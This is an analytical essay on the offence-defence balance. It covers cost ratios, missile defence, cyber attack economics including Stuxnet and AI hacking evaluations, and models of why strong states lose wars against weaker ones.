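Once analysts have costs for both sides, they often compare them. The political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways in which attack could be easier than defence. Money spent on attack might achieve more than money spent on defence, or the side that moved first might gain an advantage. Most later work has kept only the comparison of spending, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. The best-known definition comes from Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*:

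balance = cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory ÷ cost of the forces the defender has deployed

If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1, which favours defence.

Garfinkel and Dafoe object that such definitions treat success as all or nothing. Under the lottery rule, an attacker who matches the defender's effort has an even chance of winning, but he needs four times her effort for an 80 per cent chance and nine times for 90 per cent. The balance therefore cannot be calculated until the analyst chooses a level of success. A fixed ratio such as 3 to 1 also implies that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, which is true under the ratio form of the contest success function but false under the difference form.

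The attacker's goal matters as much. In the standard example, suppose the defender openly puts 10 units at each of the ten sites and the larger force always wins. An attacker who wants one site needs just over 10 units against the defender's 100, so the balance is about 0.1. If he wants all ten, he needs just over 100, and the balance is about 1.

### The cost-exchange ratio

Missile planners use a related measure, the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of countering an *additional* attack with the cost of mounting it. The American arms-control negotiator Paul Nitze made this a test for missile defence in 1985, arguing that extra defences should cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome them.

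A simple model that Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the missile-defence literature shows why the extra cost can differ from the average. If *A* missiles face *D* interceptors, spread evenly, and each interceptor stops its missile with probability *P*, the expected number that get through is

*A*(1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Suppose *P* is 80 per cent, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $2 million. A defender who fires two interceptors at each of ten missiles lets through 0.4 missiles on average and spends $4 for every $1 the attacker spends. If the attacker buys ten more missiles and the defender buys 20 more interceptors, the average rises to 0.8. To keep it no higher than 0.4, she has to fire a third interceptor at 13 of the 20 missiles, so she needs 33 more interceptors instead of 20. These cost her $66 million against the attacker's extra $10 million, which gives a cost-exchange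 ratio of 6.6 to 1.

The defender may still be right to buy the interceptors. If each missile would destroy a $500 million ship, it is well worth spending $40 million to stop nearly all of the first ten. The cost ratio becomes decisive in a long competition, because the attacker can keep adding missiles until the defender can no longer afford to respond.

### A cheap attack that does not pay

A low price per attempt can be equally misleading about the attacker's prospects. Suppose a gang can try to break into a company for $200, while the company spends $20,000 on defence. By that comparison, attack is a hundred times cheaper. But the gang first has to spend $30,000 on a software flaw and on learning how such companies work. Its chance of success is 1 per cent, and success is worth $100,000. Its payoff from one attempt is

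1,000 − 200 − 30,000 = −$29,200

But the gang can reuse its preparation, and each further target adds $800 on average, so it makes a profit from the 38th target onwards. If the preparation cost only $3,000, four targets would be enough. An expected punishment of more than $800 per attempt would make the attack unprofitable at any scale.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, expect AI to change this calculation. Attackers used to save skilled labour for valuable targets or rely on generic tools. An AI agent can adapt an attack to each of thousands of targets at little extra cost, so attacks can be profitable even if few succeed. This argument applies to attackers who want money and don't care who it comes from. It applies less to a spy who needs one document from one well-guarded network, because succeeding elsewhere wouldn't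 get him that document.

### Two estimates for Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Malone estimated that the defender spent $7 for every dollar the attacker spent. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) concluded instead that the operation probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran. The operation set back Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months.

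Slayton considers intelligence the main expense. To damage a centrifuge without being noticed, the attackers had to know the settings that controlled its pressure. Engineers often keep such knowledge in their heads, where hackers cannot reach it, so collecting it takes spies on the ground. Malone's general list of an attacker's costs omits intelligence, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Slayton's estimate is more convincing for this operation because such precise sabotage was impossible without the intelligence.

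Neither ratio explains why the attack took place. Slayton points out that both sides valued the fate of Iran's nuclear programme far above what they spent. Slayton therefore defines the balance as the value of attacking minus its cost, compared with the value of defending minus its cost. These values differ between opponents and between goals, so Slayton concludes that a balance exists only for a specific operation between specific adversaries. For example, breaking into a network to copy files may cost less than sabotaging the machinery connected to it. Skill also matters, and Slayton blames most failures of cyber defence on poor management.

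Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, welcomes the challenge to claims that attack is easy but thinks Stuxnet was probably an outlier. Natanz was an isolated, hardened plant, and most targets are neither. Valeriano also doubts that the offence-defence balance is a useful foundation, partly because it is hard to decide which tools count as offensive. One case can disprove the claim that cyber attack is always cheaper, but it can't show what is typical.

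### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Even for one pair of opponents with fixed goals, the balance may change as they invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe show this with a search for software flaws. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and repairs *D*. The chance that she has missed any given flaw is (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the expected number that only he knows is

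*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

If there are 100 flaws and both sides find equally many, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws left to the attacker |
|---|---|
| **10** | 9 |
| **25** | 19 |
| **50** | 25 |
| **75** | 19 |
| **90** | 9 |
| **100** | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Later, the defender has found so many flaws that few are known only to the attacker.

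An invasion follows the same pattern. Suppose a front has ten points, no more than 1,000 troops can usefully fight at each, and every defender stops two attackers. The defender spreads her troops evenly because she doesn't know where the attack will come. With 1,000 troops on each side, the attacker sends all of his to one point, meets 100 defenders and gets 800 through. With 2,000 each, he attacks two points and gets 1,200 through. With 5,000 each, she has 500 at every point and he gets nobody through.

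The pattern holds only if the defender can eventually cover every opening and full coverage stops the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can achieve full coverage, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before they formed a wall around a ship. If they are right, growth on both sides keeps favouring attack. Defensive drones might achieve full coverage, since they can hover and coordinate.

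The model leaves out new flaws, but a software defender has to find flaws faster than they appear. It also uses the average number of flaws that only the attacker knows, although he may need only one. If both sides find 99 of the 100 flaws, that average is just under one, but the attacker still has a 99 per cent chance of knowing the single flaw the defender missed. Against an attacker who needs only one flaw, more investment hardly helps the defender until she has found them all. She does better if both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated searches may make this overlap more likely.

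### Raising the rival's costs

A side can also change the balance by making its rival's effort more expensive. In the contest under the lottery rule where each side spends 25 on a prize worth 100, each expects a payoff of 25. Doubling the attacker's cost per unit of effort raises the defender's expected payoff to 44.4 and cuts the attacker's to 11.1. The defender should therefore pay up to 19.4 for a measure that doubles this cost, such as a system that forces the attacker to write new tools for every attack.

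The attacker now spends less in total, 22.2, because he buys fewer than half as many units. Making effort expensive weakens a rival but does not necessarily drain his budget. To drain it, a side has to threaten something he will pay heavily to protect. Advocates of American bombers in the Cold War similarly argued that the aircraft forced the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defence along its vast borders.

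Either approach can fail if the rival has a cheaper alternative. Schneier's safe-breaker, for example, could switch from bribery to threats. Threatening a rival can also harm the side that does it. Slayton warns that giving priority to offensive cyber operations makes adversaries more willing to attack, and that a government that keeps software flaws secret to use them later leaves its own infrastructure exposed to them.

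### Costs that change within months

Estimates of what cyber attackers can do may go out of date within months. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, an AI model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in April 2026. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, in every completed run and without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The median cost of a run by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

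A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found a similar jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On tests of finding unknown flaws in real systems, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

Under Ebel and Mitra's deterrence threshold, such a fall in cost could make attackers much harder to deter. In their example, with $100,000 at stake and attempts that cost $10,000 each, the defender deters the attacker by holding his chance of success per attempt to 9.5 per cent. If an attempt cost $168, she would have to hold it to 0.17 per cent, or about one in 600.

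The $168 figure is an extreme case because it covers only the cost of running the model. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A criminal would also have to obtain a model without safeguards, choose a target, make money from the access and avoid arrest.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested attack and defence together. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes between two teams of AI agents, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4. Each team defended one computer and attacked the other team's identical one. Among the 46 teams:

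| Result | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| **Attackers got into the other computer** | 28.3% |
| **Defenders repaired at least one flaw** | 54.3% |
| **Defenders also kept all services running** | 23.9% |
| **Defenders also kept every intruder out** | 15.2% |

The defenders' lead was statistically significant only when a repair counted even if it broke a service. Companies need their services to keep running, so the stricter measures are more useful. But the lack of a significant difference on those measures is weak evidence that the sides were equal, because with 46 teams the gap between 28.3 and 23.9 per cent is compatible with a true lead of more than ten points for either side. The defenders also started with full control of their computers, while the attackers had only a network address. Some of the researchers work for the company that developed the software tested, and the model is now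 several generations old.

The institute measured attack without an active defence, and Balassone and colleagues measured a 15-minute contest between sides with equal resources. Neither test measured what an attacker would gain from a real target or risk by attacking it, whether the attacker would choose that target, or how much a defender would have to spend over a year.

Forecasts of how AI will affect the balance therefore rest largely on argument. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments from the literature that AI favours attack and nine that it favours defence. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, expect attackers to benefit in the short term because the tools need much less skill than before, but think the same tools may eventually give more people access to good defence.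 Garfinkel and Dafoe predict the same pattern for the search for flaws, although nobody has measured how close defenders are to the point where the advantage shifts to them.

### Finding the cost that changes the decision

An analyst who can't pin down a cost can ask how far it would have to move before the advice changed. Ebel and Mitra's other firm, which loses 10 to a successful attack, should spend 6.9 to deter an attacker whose attempts cost him 1 each. Varying only the cost of an attempt gives:

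| Attacker's cost per attempt | Firm's best spending | Its expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| **1.0** | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| **0.8** | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| **0.7** | 0.3 | 9.5 |
| **0.5** | 0 | 9.6 |

If the attacker's costs are above about 0.75, the firm should pay for full deterrence. Below that, it should spend little or nothing and accept the losses. A fall of a quarter in the attacker's costs is enough to reverse this advice, and most estimates of those costs have a margin of error well over a quarter.

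A mistake near the switching point costs little because both policies have nearly the same total cost. Larger errors are more serious, and the loss depends on the direction of the error. If the firm assumes a cost of 0.3 and spends nothing when the true cost is 1, it loses 2.4 more than it had to. If it assumes 1 and spends 6.9 when the true cost is 0.3, the attacker still gets in 70 per cent of the time, and the firm's total is 13.9 instead of 9.8.

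The analyst should also vary the two sides' costs together if one cause could change both. Suppose new tools halve the attacker's cost to 0.5 but also make each unit of the firm's spending twice as effective. The firm should then spend 7.2 and deter the attacker, almost as it did before the new tools.

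## Checking the models against wars between unequal sides

Wars between very unequal states can help test the models, because historians know who won most of them and roughly how large each side was. Tests of Lanchester's equations against individual battles were inconclusive, but wars also involve choices the equations leave out, such as whether to keep fighting. If resources decide contests, the richer side should usually win, and a long war should favour it because it can replace its losses for longer. Political scientists became interested in the exceptions after France lost Indochina and Algeria and the United States withdrew from Vietnam.

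### What the stronger side has at stake

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of 15,000, but lost the war there in 1954 despite having nearly 200,000 troops. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, starts from the fact that the Vietnamese could not invade France. Nothing they did on the battlefield could stop the French from sending more troops, so only French politics could end the war. The war was total for the Vietnamese but limited for France, where it had to compete with the government's other goals.

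As such a war drags on, casualties, taxes and conscription create opponents at home, soldiers become less willing to risk their lives, and the dispute over the war does harm of its own. The government may then give up even though its army is undefeated. The Vietminh's victory at Dien Bien Phu involved only 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina. In Algeria, the French army destroyed the rebels' network in the capital in 1957 and never lost the military initiative, but France gave up the country in 1962. Sending more troops does not solve the problem, because an occupier that spreads its forces to control territory leaves each unit exposed, much like a Blotto player facing extra battlefields, and reinforcements increase the opposition at home.

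Mack's exceptions fit the argument. The Soviet Union considered control of Eastern Europe vital and quickly crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. White settlers in Africa stood to lose everything, so they fought harder than the distant governments that ruled them. McKenzie (2000) made the same point for American planners in *The Revenge of the Melians*, arguing that unconventional methods work best against the United States when the weaker side has a vital interest and the Americans do not.

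Before Portugal's 1974 coup, Mack argued that a dictatorship would not escape these pressures and that Portugal's ruling elite was already divided over its African wars. After the coup, Portugal left its African colonies by the end of 1975. Mack's argument was close to a forecast, but he had not said whether or when Portugal would give up.

The weak point in the argument is inferring each side's stakes from its size. Britain fought two small Boer republics in 1899 because it believed its route to India, and so its empire, depended on the Cape. American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their credibility everywhere. A modeller therefore has to estimate what winning is worth to the stronger side rather than infer it from the gap in power.

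### Two centuries of unequal wars

Arreguín-Toft (2001) made that criticism in *How the Weak Win Wars* and listed 197 wars from 1800 to 1998, mostly from the Correlates of War database. The paper measures a state's power as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces. Arreguín-Toft halved the stronger side's figure, since large states have commitments elsewhere, and included a war if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's figure.

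The full gap is therefore at least ten to one, which is less extreme than it sounds. A state meets this threshold if it has 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent, but not if it has only twice as many of each, as in the standard example. In 1965 the United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its troops. Arreguín-Toft puts the halved ratio at 53 to 1 with allies included.

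The list gives these results:

| Wars beginning in | Strong side won, all wars | Strong side won, matched strategies | Share of wars with opposed strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1800–49** | 28 of 32 (88%) | 28 of 30 (93%) | 6% |
| **1850–99** | 63 of 78 (81%) | 51 of 62 (82%) | 10% |
| **1900–49** | 27 of 42 (64%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 16% |
| **1950–98** | 21 of 44 (48%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 22% |

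Overall, the strong side won 71 per cent of the wars with a recorded outcome. An updated list in Arreguín-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, shows almost the same decline in the strong side's win rate, from 88 to 49 per cent.

Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as failures for the strong side, so the Korean War counts as a failure. His measure of power leaves out wealth, weapons and production. By this measure, China in 1894 and Russia in 1904 were each the strong side against Japan, and both lost. In some of the apparent upsets, therefore, the side with more people may have had less usable strength.

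### Matched and opposed strategies

Arreguín-Toft argues that the strong lose when they use the wrong strategy for their opponent. A strong attacker can fight directly, by attacking the enemy's forces, or indirectly, by trying to break the enemy's will through what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, such as killing civilians or bombing cities. A weak defender can fight directly, by meeting the attack, or indirectly, through guerrilla war that wears down the attacker's will. The strategies match if both sides fight directly or both fight indirectly, and otherwise they are opposed.

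| | Matched strategies | Opposed strategies |
|---|---|---|
| **Wars with known strategies and outcome** | 147 | 22 |
| **Strong side won** | 76% | 36% |
| **Average length** | 2.7 years | 4.9 years |

The supposed mechanism is delay. Guerrillas avoid battle and give up land and villages to gain time. When victory takes longer than the stronger side's public expected, its leaders have to escalate, turn to brutality or look incompetent. In this account, the political weakness that Mack described matters only when a war takes longer than people expected. An army that attacks the civilians who feed and hide the guerrillas can win quickly, but Arreguín-Toft warns that it then fails to secure its political aims once the fighting ends, as France did in Algeria.

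The Vietnam War included all four combinations. The United States lost the bombing campaign against the North's air defences and the campaign to find guerrillas in the countryside. It won the battles against regular units and the campaign to kill the guerrillas' leaders. Unequal stakes cannot easily explain these differences, because the opponents and the war were the same throughout. This is the best evidence for Arreguín-Toft's theory. The theory explains less well how the war ended. Arreguín-Toft holds that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969 and that public opinion forced them out four years later, which is largely Mack's account.

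### What else could produce the pattern

With only 22 wars in the opposed group, the coding of a few cases matters. Some of the coding depended on whether the strategy worked. Arreguín-Toft counted a bombing campaign as barbarism if it went on killing civilians after damage reports had cast serious doubt on its effectiveness, so an effective campaign was less likely to enter the category. Other cases were hard to classify. Russia beat the Murids of the Caucasus by felling Chechnya's forests and then shelling their strongholds. Arreguín-Toft treats this as an indirect attack, but another analyst might call it direct. If a side changed strategy during a war, only its last strategy counted.

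The article is inconsistent about Vietnam. A footnote puts the war in the opposed group, but the list puts it in the matched group, and the published test statistic is consistent with the list. The list also puts Algeria, French Indochina and the Soviet war in Afghanistan in the matched group. Moving all four wars to the opposed group would raise the weak side's success rate there from 64 to 69 per cent. Also moving four guerrilla wars that the strong side won (the Murid War, the Second Seminole War, the Second Philippine War and Malaya) would lower it to 60 per cent. The link between strategy and outcome therefore holds under a fair amount of recoding.

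The evidence supports the explanation of the trend less well. Even when strategies matched, the strong side failed in 2 of 30 wars in the first half-century and 12 of 30 in the last. If the failure rates for matched and opposed strategies had stayed at their whole-period averages, the growing share of opposed strategies would have raised the strong side's overall failure rate by six or seven percentage points, but it rose by about 40.

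Delay alone cannot explain the trend either. Sorting the wars by their start and end years gives the strong side these victories:

| | Under five years | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Began before 1950** | 95 of 125 (76%) | 23 of 27 (85%) |
| **Began 1950–98** | 16 of 27 (59%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |

Before 1950, the side with more resources usually won long wars, such as Russia's 29-year war against the Murids. Since then, it has usually lost them. This suggests that something other than the length of wars changed around 1950, such as how much large states would give up to keep distant territory or how much help their opponents received. The pattern does not show that time itself once helped the stronger side, because a war's length depends partly on how determined both sides are to keep fighting.

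Arreguín-Toft checked the effect of outside help by looking only at weak sides that received no support short of troops. They were still about three times as likely to win when the two sides' strategies were opposed as when they matched. Support is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect of strategy, but it may still be important and may have contributed to the trend. The list of wars also leaves out those in which the balance of forces became much more even, which would include some where a powerful ally joined in. Mack gives examples of outside pressure that troop counts would not reveal. The United States made the Dutch settle with Indonesia's nationalists by threatening to cut off their Marshall Plan aid, and it paid most of the financial cost of France's war in Indochina.

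Weak sides may also have become more selective about which wars they fight, and this is harder to rule out. Suppose strong states threaten 100 weak ones. Eighty would have a 10 per cent chance of winning a war, and the other twenty, with better terrain or more determined people, would have an even chance. If all 100 fight, the weak side wins about 18 per cent of the wars, but if the eighty give in, it wins about half. Many peoples whom European empires attacked in the nineteenth century had little choice about whether to fight. If later weak sides fought mainly when they had good prospects, the strong side's record would have worsened even if nothing about the fighting had changed.

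However, a strong state should also avoid those twenty opponents if it can recognise them. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the states that started wars won more than 70 per cent of them before 1900 but only about a third since 1945. Not all of those states were the stronger side, but if they went to war expecting to win, many of them misjudged their chances. A model with fully informed players cannot represent that kind of mistake.

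### War aims and the use of forces

The political scientist Patricia Sullivan distinguished conflicts by what the stronger side was trying to achieve. An army can seize territory or remove a government without the enemy's agreement, but it cannot change a government's policy unless that government gives in. A 2008 study listed in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* compared military interventions by major powers. Those with aims that force alone could achieve lasted 15 months on average, and 75 per cent succeeded. Those that needed the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average, and fewer than half succeeded. The stronger side can use the size of the forces defending a city to estimate its losses in taking it, but it has to guess how much suffering the enemy will accept before giving in.

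Sullivan also applied a model to 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War in which a major power fought a weaker opponent. According to the University of Georgia's *power play*, the model put the chance of success at 7 per cent for the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and 93 per cent for the United States in the 1991 Gulf War, and was right in 80 per cent of conflicts. Always predicting a win for the stronger side would have been right in 48 per cent of the wars since 1950 on Arreguín-Toft's list, although the two sets of wars differ. The 80 per cent figure measures how well the model fits past wars, and the model might do less well on new ones.

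Stephen Biddle's 2004 book *Military Power* concerns battles. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), Biddle sorted existing theories of victory into those based on numbers, on technology and on how forces are used. He favours the third, arguing that troops can survive modern weapons if they disperse, use cover and coordinate movement with supporting fire, and can lose if they don't, even with better equipment. According to a 2005 review, Biddle's theory gives the way forces are used as big a role as their size and technology.

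The book's three case studies are the German breakthrough on the Somme in 1918, the failed British breakout from Normandy in Operation Goodwood in 1944 and the Gulf War. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* notes that these seemed likely to favour the rival theories, but that Biddle's did better in all three and in later statistical tests and simulations. Another review of *Military Power* points out that the book excludes guerrilla and nuclear conflict, so Biddle does not try to explain Vietnam or Algeria. But his theory may help explain conventional upsets such as the Six-Day War of 1967, which Arreguín-Toft's theory predicts wrongly. Both sides fought directly, and Israel, the weaker side by population and troops, won within a week.

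### The case for material strength

Despite these exceptions, material strength is the best single guide to who will win. Arreguín-Toft concludes that it explains most outcomes since 1800 by itself. The list of wars probably understates the effect of strength, because it leaves out weak states that gave in to threats without fighting.

Material strength should decide the outcome most reliably when both sides are willing to use everything they have. Mack gives the two world wars as examples of such total wars. Neither side could withdraw, so the political limits on mobilisation largely disappeared, and population and production determined how long each could replace its losses, as in Bellany's equations. Even a guerrilla strategy may fail against a strong side that keeps fighting. Paraguay lost its war of 1864 to 1870 against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, although Arreguín-Toft lists the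 two sides' strategies as opposed.

### Where each explanation belongs in a model

| Explanation | Part of the model | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Mack** | Value of winning and cost of continuing | An undefeated army goes home because the prize no longer seems worth the cost |
| **Arreguín-Toft** | Set of actions | The same opponents get different results when one changes its way of fighting |
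| **Sullivan** | Rule of victory | The same army can seize a place but fail to change a government's policy |
| **Biddle** | Effect of each unit | A smaller regular army beats a larger one by using its forces better |
| **Material strength** | Budget | The strong side wins more often as the gap widens |

The first and last rows could conflict. If a wider gap lowers the strong side's stakes, as Mack argues, the strong side might succeed no more often, or even less often, as the gap grows. Arreguín-Toft's published list doesn't give the size of each gap, so it can't show whether this happens.

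Formal models anticipated some of these findings. In 1962, before American combat units went to Vietnam, Deitchman's equations showed how a few hidden fighters could beat a much larger force that could not see them. Models in which each side chooses its effort also explain why a huge budget may go unused. At the peak, the United States had about 500,000 troops in Vietnam, less than a quarter of one per cent of its population. North Vietnam's armed forces had numbered 256,000 in 1965. The American advantage was therefore about fifty to one in potential power but about two to one in troops, leaving aside the South Vietnamese who fought on each side. Tullock's contest model came after the war, but he built it to study lobbying rather than to fit this case.

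Other findings fit the models only after the modeller has chosen suitable numbers. If a side commits 3.2 times as much effort as its opponent, it wins 76 per cent of the time under the lottery rule. With Hwang's two estimates of the exponent, the figure is 69 or 98 per cent. An overall success rate of 71 per cent is therefore weak evidence for any one rule. A modeller can reproduce the decline since 1800 by lowering the value of winning or raising the cost of fighting, but no model in this literature predicted that either would change. The war-of-attrition model matches Mack's account only if each side might be a type that never quits. In the simplest mixed equilibrium, the side with higher costs wins more often, the opposite of what Mack describes.

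Most of the models fix the value of winning at the start, so they miss changes in what the sides want. French repression united Algerians who had not supported the rebels, and American bombing strengthened North Vietnam's resolve. Most also treat each side as a single player, although Mack's explanation depends on quarrels within the stronger side. And they usually let a side choose any action it has the resources for. The American army had trained and equipped itself for a war against the Soviet Union in Europe and could not easily become a different kind of army in Vietnam. A modeller can include that limit by removing actions from the army's options, but has to study the army to learn which ones to remove.
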